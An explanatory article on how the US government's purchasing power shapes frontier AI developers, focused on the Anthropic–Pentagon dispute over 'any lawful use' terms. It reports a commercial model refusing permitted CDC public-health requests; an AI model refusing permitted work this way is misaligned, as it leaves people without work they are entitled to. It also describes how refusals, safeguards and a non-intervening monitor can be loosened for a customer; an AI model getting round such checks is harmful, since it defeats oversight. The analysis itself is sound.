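# Government purchasing power over AI developers, and AI companies that depend on one customer

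## How governments buy AI systems

Government purchasing power over AI developers is the influence a government gains over companies that build AI systems by being their customer. Governments exert it through procurement conditions, which a seller must accept to win or keep a government contract. Many conditions are routine, such as a security standard or a delivery date. Others concern how an AI model answers political questions, which requests it refuses, or which uses the seller may forbid. In 2025 and 2026 the US government presented conditions of this second kind to the frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic ended up in court against the government after refusing to let the military use its model for every lawful purpose.

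Governments have reason to care about contract terms because, as Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, most public-sector AI systems come from private vendors. Officials choose among these systems largely on information from the vendors themselves. The researchers read 39 disclosure forms that vendors had completed for US local governments and found that the answers often lacked the detail on design and testing that an official would need to judge the product. A buyer who cannot inspect a product may try to write requirements into the contract instead, but the same lack of information makes it hard to check whether the vendor has met them.

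Three US federal bodies matter most in buying AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, writes purchasing rules for agencies, including two 2025 memoranda on AI. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from. The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) buys for the armed forces. A single policy can involve several of these bodies. When President Trump ordered in July 2025 that agencies buy only ideologically neutral language models, a White House official told reporters that GSA would probably draft the contract wording, according to FedScoop's *Vetting of ‘ideological bias’ in AI models* (2025).

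### What a developer sells

The basic product is a large language model, software that has learned patterns from a large body of text and uses them to write, answer questions, produce computer code and, when connected to other programs, carry out tasks. Customers can buy metered access, where their software sends text to the model over a network and the developer charges for each token (a word or piece of a word) that goes in or comes out. They can also buy subscriptions, which give each employee a login to a finished product such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* puts the normal licence fee at $15 per user per month.

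A government model is one that the developer has trained or configured for government customers. Anthropic's is Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work that the Pentagon has used since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit. A developer's ordinary commercial model may not suit an agency's work. In 2025, according to the same ruling, the commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

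The military may have wanted to go further. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The document lists "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates" among the things OpenAI was to deliver. OpenAI says that this was a draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. Whether it was the draft or the signed version, someone at the Pentagon wrote the request down, so the document is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such models, though it does little to show that the Pentagon received them.

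Large agreements also include staff and advice. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) examined more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract papers and found that all four developers had promised prototypes, briefings on their models and on coming trends, risk forecasts, and staff for simulated exercises. The Pentagon could brief them in return on its missions and plans. A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement provides for company engineers to work inside military units.

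### Four routes to a purchase

The simplest route is a direct agreement between an agency and a developer. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made four of these in the summer of 2025, with OpenAI in June and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. They are legally "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal contracts. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a study by Congress's auditors, explains that the two sides start from a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiate terms to fit the project. The Pentagon uses these agreements to attract companies that dislike the usual accounting and intellectual property rules, and it committed over $16 billion to prototypes this way in fiscal year 2024. If a company won the work in a competition and its prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can give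 it the production contract without another competition. Because there is little standard wording for AI, the two sides have to negotiate what a model may refuse and what the customer may do with it.

Agencies can also buy AI systems through government-wide price deals negotiated by GSA. Its OneGov program, which began in 2025, attempts to "treat the federal government as a single buyer", according to Nextgov's *GSA inks OneGov deal with Grok AI* (2025). GSA settles a price with the developer once, and any agency can then order, usually from a reseller.

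An agency can also get a model through its cloud provider, the company that already rents it computing power. This can be quicker, because the provider may hold security approvals that the developer lacks. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) noted that Microsoft's Azure cloud had clearance to run OpenAI's models at the highest classification level months before OpenAI won its own Pentagon agreement.

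Finally, a contractor can build the model into its own product and sell that to the government. Claude reached the military's classified systems through Palantir, a data analysis company. In February 2026 it was still the only model available there, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok ran on unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Military staff may therefore use a developer's model through software that carries another company's name.

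How a government buys an AI system determines who has promised what to whom. When the Pentagon used Claude Gov through a partner's platform, the partner had agreed to Anthropic's terms of use. If a government condition appears only in the contractor's contract, it binds the developer only when the contractor passes it on. Under a direct agreement, the government and the developer make their commitments to each other.

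### Ceilings and spending

Headlines about government contracts usually give the ceiling, which is the most the government may spend under the agreement. The government is legally committed to pay only a sum called the obligation. In the Pentagon's 2025 agreements, the ceiling was a hundred times the initial obligation. CDAO (2025) announced a ceiling of $200 million for each of the four developers. The award notices for Anthropic and Google in the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) show $1,999,998 obligated to each at signing, and OpenAI's June notice shows the same amount.

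Large Pentagon technology contracts often tie most of their money to options that officials may never exercise. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) suggested that OpenAI's agreement might be an exception, because the Pentagon expected the work to take about a year rather than many. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a federal contracts database, suggests otherwise. It shows that by March 31, 2026, the Pentagon had extended the end date by a year, to June 2027, and raised the award's value by one dollar.

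Public records may well understate the total. The journalist Jack Poulson explains in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that agreements of this type do not appear on USAspending, the government's main spending website. Poulson found a separate $3.5 million contract for OpenAI to train staff at US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. It had paid out more than the $200 million agreement had, but had drawn almost no attention. Classified work and sales through contractors are even harder to trace. Even so, the obligations show that the Pentagon had guaranteed almost none of the money in a $200 million agreement. It could let the agreement lapse without owing the developer anything more.

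### The one-dollar deals

GSA's first OneGov deals for AI cost agencies almost nothing. MeriTalk's *GSA OneGov Lines Up $1 Pricing on ChatGPT for Feds* reported that GSA announced in August 2025 that any federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1. MeriTalk reported the same price for Anthropic's deal, which came later that month. Google charged $0.47 per agency, according to GSA. In September, GSA (2025) announced a deal for xAI's Grok at $0.42, which it described as the lowest price and longest term up to then. Each of these prices covered a whole agency, whereas 10,000 subscriptions at $15 per user per month would cost $1.8 million a year.

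| Product | Price in the 2025 deal | Price in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off tokens, until December 2028 |
| Anthropic's Claude | $1 per agency | 40% off tokens, until January 2029 |
| Google's Gemini | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency, until February 2027 |
| xAI's Grok | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency, until March 2027 |

The current prices come from GSA's *Buy SI*, a list for federal buyers. (GSA now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to write AI.)

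The sellers wanted agencies to adopt their tools. OpenAI told FedScoop that the program had "helped jump-start partnerships across dozens of federal organizations" (*OneGov AI deals are ending*, 2026). By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people. Google's reseller told customers that they would have to renew at a per-user price once the promotion ended. Quartz's *Microsoft joins Google in offering billions in cloud discounts* said that companies making similar offers for cloud services wanted to create dependence in a customer that almost never leaves.

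Whether the deals strengthened or weakened the government as a buyer is disputed. GSA's Laura Stanton argues that scattered purchasing wastes the government's buying power, because each agency negotiates alone and ends up with different terms. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, replies that the discounts used up the advantage, writing that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal." Once employees rely on a tool for their daily work, leaving it is costly whatever a rival charges, and the seller knows this at renewal. Federal purchasing rules warn against below-cost entry prices for that reason.

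The renewals so far benefit both sides. In September 2026 OpenAI replaced its $1 deal with charges based on use, in an agreement that runs through 2028 (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic followed in October, with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). An agency's bill now grows with every request its staff make, and analysts cited by Wilkinson warn that such bills are hard to predict. Tillipman expected roughly this change. But GSA obtained large discounts for more than two years, and both companies also offer them to state and local governments, so the government had not lost all its bargaining power.

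### What shapes a model's behaviour

A condition about behaviour could take effect in five main places in the product. The earliest is initial training, or pre-training, in which the developer repeatedly adjusts the model to predict what comes next in a vast quantity of text. This stage gives the model its knowledge and most of its ability. It is an awkward place to satisfy one customer because it is slow and very expensive, and every version of the model that the developer sells is built on it.

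Post-training comes next and shapes how the model answers, what it refuses and what values it shows. The developer trains the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers by people or other models. Post-training costs far less than initial training, and a developer can do it differently for different customers, which is one way to make a government model.

Instructions supplied at run time are ordinary sentences that the developer or customer places ahead of the user's request, often in a hidden text called a system prompt. A system prompt might tell the model to present several views on a contested question. These instructions don't change the model's training, and anyone with access to the system prompt can rewrite it in minutes.

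Safeguards are software around a model that detects or blocks certain requests or answers. Who runs them varies. In the commercial version of Claude, they can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which cannot intervene and records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see. OpenAI says that under its 2026 agreement for classified networks, its model runs only in the cloud, behind safeguards that the company itself operates and updates.

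The usage policy is the part of the contract that lists what a customer may not do with a model. The customer promises to follow it, but the policy does not technically prevent prohibited uses. Anthropic's policy for its Pentagon work was looser than its commercial one and allowed, for instance, the analysis of foreign intelligence. However, the company could not directly see what the military did with the model and had no technical means of enforcing the remaining limits.

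Restrictions on a model can be set in several places, and changing one can leave the others unchanged. If a developer deletes a restriction from its usage policy, the model may still refuse requests that the contract now permits, because the refusals come from post-training. A buyer who wants the model to fulfil those requests has to ask for a change in its behaviour as well as permission.

Three questions remain about a government's power as a customer. The first is whether a contract clause backed by perhaps $2 million changes the models that a frontier developer builds. The second is whether using that power is only a buyer's choice, like any other customer's, or becomes compulsion when the buyer is also the state. The third is whether an AI developer that came to depend on a single government customer could survive on those terms.

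## How much bargaining power the government has

The US government is a small customer for the largest AI developers. The $200 million ceiling on Anthropic's Pentagon agreement is roughly what the company took in from all its customers in one day in the third quarter of 2026. But the government can also affect what other customers spend. Many companies sell to the government and have to follow its rules, and some companies with no government business may avoid a supplier that the government has denounced. Anthropic's executives estimated that the government could cost the company billions of dollars in these ways, far more than it would pay under the agreement.

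### Direct contracts

US-listed companies must disclose any customer that accounts for 10 percent or more of revenue. Anthropic, which published a prospectus in October 2026 before a planned public share sale, had no such customer in the first nine months of the year. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra that draws on the prospectus, puts the five largest customers' combined share of revenue at about 25 percent. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. A November amendment to the prospectus showed third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At that pace, a customer would have to spend nearly $7 billion a year to account for 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue.

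The Pentagon agreement falls far short of that. Anthropic announced it as a two-year agreement, so its ceiling averages $100 million a year. In February 2026, when the dispute with the Pentagon came to a head, the company's run rate (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $14 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026). The agreement could therefore bring in at most 0.7 percent of revenue. By the third quarter, $100 million was only 0.15 percent.

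Anthropic expected more government business than this one agreement. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, told a court in March that existing and expected Pentagon contracts were worth more than $150 million a year. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarises this and other sworn declarations by company executives. Ramasamy expected annual public-sector revenue to pass $500 million in 2026, just under 4 percent of the February run rate, and to reach several billion dollars within five years. A developer deciding whether to give up a government contract has to consider the future business it expects as well as current payments.

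The Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, is also small relative to OpenAI's finances. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter by capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its operating loss at $20.92 billion, based on accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. If the Pentagon paid the full $200 million in a single year, it would cover three and a half days of that loss. *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*, by the consultancy TBR, puts the same sum at 0.8 percent of OpenAI's rumoured run rate of $25 billion in early 2026. The share must be smaller still for Google, which has an enormous advertising business. But $100 million from the Pentagon would make it a major customer of a young developer with revenue of less than $1 billion a year.

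The ceilings of the Pentagon's four 2025 agreements add up to $800 million, equal to a little over four days of Anthropic's third-quarter sales. Total federal spending on AI is certainly higher, since this sum leaves out civilian agencies, classified work and sales through contractors. But even if it were several times higher, the government would still be a minor customer of the biggest developers. In the general market for language models, it is far from being a monopsony, a buyer large enough to set the terms.

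### Contractors and private customers

The government has more influence over companies that sell to it. Some of these companies build Anthropic's Claude into products for federal agencies, and others use it in their own offices. On February 27, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, created a problem for both groups by announcing that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The announcement accompanied a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products as a security danger.

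Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, estimated that the company could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers who depend on the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which blocked the measures on March 26, found that many contractors had been looking to end their reliance on Claude before then. Outside defence, Anthropic lost more than $100 million in expected sales because one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration.

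Read literally, Hegseth's order would have covered Anthropic's suppliers as well as its customers. Google has its own Pentagon contract and, as Sacra notes, is one of Anthropic's largest sources of computing power. If Google had obeyed the broadest reading of the order, Anthropic might have struggled to run its models for any customer.

Private customers reacted within days. Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, reported that the designation had disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions. Another customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company halved a $10 million one, citing the "situation" with the Pentagon. Together, these put about $200 million of private business in doubt, as much as the ceiling of the Pentagon agreement. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with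 it.

Rao estimated that the government's actions could reduce Anthropic's total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", after adjusting for how likely each customer was to take the broadest view of the ban. Since Anthropic expected only about half a billion dollars a year from the public sector, most of the threatened loss must have been in companies' private use of Claude. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cites people with inside knowledge who put the figure at tens of billions of dollars over the coming years, counting direct and indirect contracts.

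These numbers come from interested parties. Anthropic was asking for an emergency court order and had to show serious harm, which gave its executives a reason to choose high estimates. The company later gave investors similar warnings, though without a figure. It said it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026) and that customers might delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). These warnings are weak confirmation of the estimates, because companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus.

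Anthropic's revenue then grew by 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. This growth does not show that the executives had exaggerated, because their estimates assumed a ban in full force, and the court suspended the ban after four weeks. Nobody knows how many customers would have left if the ban had continued, or how much faster the company would have grown without the dispute.

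### A simple model of the decision

A short formula can show how these sums might affect a developer's choice. It is an illustration, and real companies consider much more than this. Suppose that the government asks for a change in how an AI model behaves. Let v be the yearly value of the contract and p the yearly cost of any penalty for refusing, beyond losing the contract. The developer can meet the condition in two ways. It can make a separate government version, at a yearly cost of f, or it can change the model that all its customers share and lose d in sales elsewhere. It complies when

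v + p > the smaller of f and d.

The left side is what the developer loses by refusing, and the right side is the cost of the cheaper way to comply. With v at $100 million and total revenue at $14 billion, a change to the shared model that drove away 1 percent of other sales would cost about $140 million. The table shows four cases in millions of dollars a year. The values of f and the first three values of p are invented, and the last value of p is based on reading "multiple billions" as two billion.

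| Case | v | p | f | d | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, expensive separate version | 100 | 0 | 300 | 140 | Refuses |
| No penalty, cheap separate version | 100 | 0 | 60 | 140 | Makes a government version |
| Small penalty, expensive separate version | 100 | 50 | 300 | 140 | Changes the shared model |
| Penalty in the billions | 100 | 2,000 | 300 | 140 | Changes the shared model |

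In the first case, the contract is too small to justify the change, but a penalty of only about $40 million, or 0.3 percent of the company's revenue, would reverse the decision. A government that can impose even a small penalty outside the contract therefore has much more power than its spending suggests. The last two cases also affect people with no connection to the government, because a separate version is expensive and the developer gives every customer the model that the government asked for.

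The table overstates the government's bargaining power because it counts revenue instead of profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 15 percent. At that margin, $100 million in sales would leave $15 million in profit, and a separate version costing $60 million would no longer be worth building unless the company also faced a penalty. The true profit on one extra contract could be higher, since the company pays for research whether or not it wins the contract. The table also uses the contract's ceiling for v, although the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million at signing.

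A penalty in the billions outweighs all of these refinements. With p at $2 billion, refusing makes financial sense only if a separate version would cost more than $2.1 billion a year and changing the shared model would reduce other sales by more than 15 percent.

### Why Anthropic refused

The formula gets Anthropic's decision wrong. The Pentagon demanded "any lawful use", a contract term that would let it use Claude for any legal purpose. Anthropic already had a government model with its own usage policy, and it agreed to drop most of that policy's restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Deleting two restrictions from a contract costs almost nothing, so f was close to zero even if some retraining might have followed. The formula therefore predicts that Anthropic would accept for the sake of the contract alone, but Anthropic refused even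 after Hegseth threatened it with the designation.

The formula leaves out the company's purpose. Anthropic told the court that giving up the two limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Companies often make such claims, but Anthropic's legal structure gives its leaders unusual freedom to act on them. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. Once the shares are on sale, the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Investors who would have preferred the Pentagon's money could not easily force the company to give up the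 limits.

Anthropic had also turned down revenue before. In its public statement on the dispute, it wrote that it had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which is more than the Pentagon agreement was worth. But the company also estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion, according to Sacra. Violations can be difficult to catch, but Anthropic seems to have been stricter with the Pentagon, which asked for permission openly, than it managed to be with many private customers.

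AI companies also have to consider their staff, since AI researchers can usually find work at a rival. In 2018, Google employees revolted over Project Maven, which used AI to analyse aerial surveillance images for the military. The company dropped its bid to renew the contract, according to Fortune (2026). In Anthropic's case, some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting the company. Anthropic's leaders could reasonably have worried that their own researchers would leave if the company accepted the condition, though the brief doesn't prove that they would have.

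Refusing may also have improved Anthropic's reputation. When OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent in a day and downloads of Claude rose 51 percent over the weekend, according to data that Quartz cites. New paid subscriptions to Claude had already surged between the first reports of the dispute and Anthropic's public statement in late February. The number of clients spending at least $1 million a year more than doubled after February. That increase is harder to attribute to the dispute, because sales to businesses were already growing very quickly. Anthropic's run rate went from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $14 billion before the break with the Pentagon. Still, a company that expects some customers to admire a refusal should subtract their spending from p.

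Finally, Anthropic may have doubted that the penalty would last. Officials normally use the designation against contractors tied to foreign adversaries, and its use against an American company was highly unusual, according to experts cited in OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026). Hegseth had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, under which the government can direct companies to supply what national defence requires. That threat implied that Claude was essential to national security, which was hard to reconcile with treating it as a danger.

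Adding two terms to the formula accounts for these points. Let r be the probability that the penalty stands, and c the value the company places on its commitments, staff and reputation. The developer complies when v + rp is greater than c plus the smaller of f and d. If Anthropic thought there was a 10 percent chance of losing $2 billion, the expected penalty was $200 million. With f near zero, it would refuse if c was more than $300 million a year. If it thought the penalty was certain, c would have to exceed $2.1 billion for it to refuse. Nobody outside the company knows which probability is closer to its own estimate, so the refusal doesn't prove that Anthropic valued its principles at billions of dollars.

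The courts have not yet given a clear answer on r. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in August. In September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted 2–1 to uphold a second designation, which the government had made under another law (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

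A penalty gives a company a reason to comply only if complying prevents the penalty. During the lawsuit, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its model whatever the contract allowed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27. If so, p belonged on both sides of the comparison and should have cancelled out. But Anthropic's leaders could not have known this at the time, because Hegseth had told them three days earlier that the designation would follow if they did not agree.

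### What each side could do without a deal

A party's outside option is what it gets if there is no deal. The better that option is, the less the party has to concede. Anthropic's was very good at first, because it could keep selling to everyone else. It was also short of computing power, so any capacity the Pentagon did not use could serve another customer. According to Sacra, Anthropic spent $5 billion on expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter. Amodei, the chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to a different supplier.

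A buyer facing such a seller can offer more money or make the seller's outside option worse. The designation made Anthropic's outside option worse. Before it, Anthropic would have lost $100 million a year by walking away. Afterwards, it could also lose the business of defence contractors and nervous banks. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepts that it can lose v, because the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. It disputes only p, objecting to the use of a law meant to stop sabotage.

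The Pentagon had weaker alternatives to Claude than its officials suggested. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". Claude was then still the only frontier model on the military's classified systems. Insiders told Axios that competitors might need months to match it for military work. President Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, which suggests that officials did not expect a quick replacement either. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, a senior Pentagon official was still exchanging draft contract language with Amodei and wrote that "we are very close here."

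The government gained bargaining power by clearing other suppliers for classified work. By March 9, Pentagon officials had announced that xAI's and OpenAI's models could also run on classified systems, OPB reported. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude is worth $500 million a year to the Pentagon. If there is no substitute, the Pentagon loses all of that by walking away, and Anthropic can insist on burdensome terms. A rival's model strengthens the Pentagon's position even if it is worse than Claude. If it is worth $450 million, the Pentagon loses only $50 million by switching, and it will reject any restriction that it thinks would cost more than that.

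A new model can shift bargaining power from the government to the developer. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, which it initially offered for defensive cybersecurity work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA soon began deploying it, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. The administration had earlier declared that it would never do business with Anthropic again. A seller's bargaining power over the government seems to depend heavily on how far ahead its latest model is, and its lead can change several times a year.

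If every frontier developer rejected the same condition, the government would have no good substitute. But each developer gains by accepting when another refuses. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology noted that Anthropic's peers, including Meta, Google and xAI, were willing to accept such terms. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. The money was minor for OpenAI, but TBR argues that Anthropic's exclusion made OpenAI the default choice for defence buyers, which should bring it further contracts. A developer deciding whether to refuse therefore has to consider what a competitor would gain as well as what it would lose itself.

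Competition can also make a developer more reluctant to comply. Many companies use both Claude and OpenAI's models and move work between them as new versions appear. If a change made for the government annoys these customers, they can easily leave, which raises d. The government benefits most from rival sellers when its condition affects only a government version of the model.

Other developers have seen what happened to Anthropic. Trade associations representing government contractors told the court that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, and the company disabled the models for all customers until the government lifted the restrictions. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next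 model, for fear of losing billions to a similar order. A developer negotiating with the government now has to assign some value to p, even if no official has made a threat.

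## From a contract clause to a change in the model

A developer that accepts a procurement condition has to turn it into a change in its product. A contract clause usually describes a result, such as a model that will help with a certain kind of work, and leaves the method to the developer. The developer's lawyers and engineers have to find out what prevents that result. A lawyer may be able to fix the problem in an afternoon, or the developer may have to retrain the model.

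Anthropic does not allow civilian customers to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, according to the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that opened its California lawsuit. Intelligence agencies needed permission to do this, so the company wrote an addendum to its usage policy for government customers. Even with permission, a safeguard could still block the requests, the model could refuse them, or it could answer badly because it is weak in the language of the documents, and each of these problems has a different solution.

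### What each layer costs to change

Developers don't publish their costs by layer, so the amounts in this table are rough estimates.

| Layer | What the developer does | Rough cost | Other customers | How the buyer can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Redrafts a clause | Lawyers' time | Unaffected if the change is in an addendum | By reading it |
| Run-time instructions | Writes and tests a system prompt | Days of staff time and a few more tokens per request | Unaffected | By reading the prompt and testing answers |
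| Safeguards | Adjusts, replaces or switches off a detector | Weeks of engineering | Unaffected if the government has its own copy | By sending requests that should get through |
| Post-training | Trains on new examples and ratings, then repeats its tests | Thousands to millions of dollars | Affected if they share the model | Only by testing |
| Data for initial training | Selects different text and trains a new model | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars | Affected, since every version is built on it | Hardly at all |

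Run-time instructions are almost as cheap as a new policy. The developer could write a system prompt saying that the model's users are authorised analysts working with lawfully collected material. If the prompt is 1,000 tokens long and tokens cost $3 per million, it adds 0.3 cents to each request, or $30,000 over ten million requests. A system prompt works best when the model has no strong tendency either way. If the model has learned to refuse something firmly, it may still refuse regardless of the prompt. Developers often want this, because otherwise anyone could get past a refusal by claiming to be an authorised analyst.

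A developer can easily switch off a safeguard for one customer if that customer's copy of the model runs on separate computers. The customer can then send requests that the safeguard would have stopped. If those requests are still refused, the cause may be the model itself, but a user often can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a safeguard.

To change the model's own refusals, the developer has to do more post-training on requests like those the analysts will make, then repeat its safety tests. A narrow adjustment needs little computing power, and most of the money goes on expert staff, suitable examples and testing. Anthropic already makes versions of its models, including Claude Opus 4.6, without the training that discourages harmful answers, for use in its own safety research. Producing a model that refuses less is therefore not technically hard, but making it reliable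 enough for an agency takes more work.

If an agency needs a model that knows an uncommon language better, the developer can train an existing model further on text in that language, which costs far less than repeating the initial training.

### Claude Gov

Anthropic used feedback from national security agencies to improve how its government model, Claude Gov, handles classified information, understands important languages and analyzes cybersecurity data. Anthropic describes the version for classified networks as custom fine-tuned, meaning it gave an existing model further training instead of building one from scratch. Claude Gov is also less likely than the commercial model to refuse work involving classified documents, military operations or threat analysis.

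The company loosened its other safeguards to match. Claude Gov's monitor cannot block requests, and the usage policy for the Pentagon's work permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

Once Claude Gov is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down, and the model doesn't learn or deteriorate by itself. Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software, so changing its behaviour requires training a new model to replace it. Before a new model goes into use, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test its security and evaluate its behaviour. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with people's answers and with earlier results. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these evaluations and only responds to feedback.

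This account comes mostly from a sworn declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, who had an interest in showing that the company could not interfere. The government had a strong incentive to dispute it but did not. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed and noted that the government had relied on the description of the testing.

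Anthropic told the court that it had neither trained nor tested any Claude model, including Claude Gov, for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. If the company had signed the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, the military would have gained permission to use Claude in this way, but the model would have been the same. Making it suitable would have required new training and extensive testing, which the words "any lawful use" do not clearly oblige a developer to do.

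### When an agency buys the commercial model

In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), although the agency's work was presumably permitted. It probably refused because questions from a public health agency can look dangerous when a stranger asks them. Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological weapons, for instance, and a disease specialist may ask about the same organisms as someone who wants to misuse them.

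Amodei later wrote to the Pentagon that the problem was "almost resolved". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or negligence or was unhappy with the solution.

At a hearing in July 2026, the Pentagon's lawyer argued that a guardrail had stopped the CDC from using Claude in a permitted way, and that the same thing could happen when soldiers' lives were at risk (Parloff, 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a live account of the proceedings). The D.C. Circuit also gave weight to such refusals, noting that Claude's restrictions had more than once prevented government users from completing tasks.

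The episode supports one of the Pentagon's points, that a buyer with every permission it needs can still get a refusal at a bad moment because the developer did not foresee the buyer's work. But it is poor evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a model, because the restrictions were part of a product sold to everyone, and Anthropic helped to get around them when it learned of the problem. An agency that needs unusual answers should order a government model, or at least test the commercial one on its own work before relying on it, though many agencies will do neither when a commercial subscription costs them a dollar.

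### Why deleting a term may leave the model unchanged

Anthropic trains its commercial models to follow a constitution, a document describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. The company's chief science officer told the D.C. Circuit that these values include respect for privacy and political freedom. If Anthropic had deleted its contractual ban on mass surveillance of Americans, a model with those values might still have refused to help with such surveillance.

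It isn't clear that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain the model. Parloff reported that the Pentagon's lawyer told the court in July that the department had never asked for a special model and wanted to use the existing product without limits imposed from outside. But in the same hearing, the lawyer described restrictions inside the model as a danger. Changing the usage policy does little for a buyer worried about restrictions of that kind.

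The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 covers its main, generally available models, and Anthropic acknowledges in it that some models trained for specialised uses do not fully fit. An outsider therefore cannot tell from it which parts apply to a government model such as Claude Gov, or how that model would behave. In the late 2025 version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI stated a few principles for all deployments, including that nobody should use its models for mass surveillance. This public commitment is broader, but it does not specify what a particular government version will refuse.

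Neither document gives a buyer or the public a list of differences between the commercial and government models. Such a list would be more useful than another statement of general values because it would show what the government had asked the developer to change.

### One model or two

A separate government version protects other customers from a preference they may dislike. It also lets the developer give a vetted agency abilities that would be dangerous if the public had them, such as help with offensive cyber operations.

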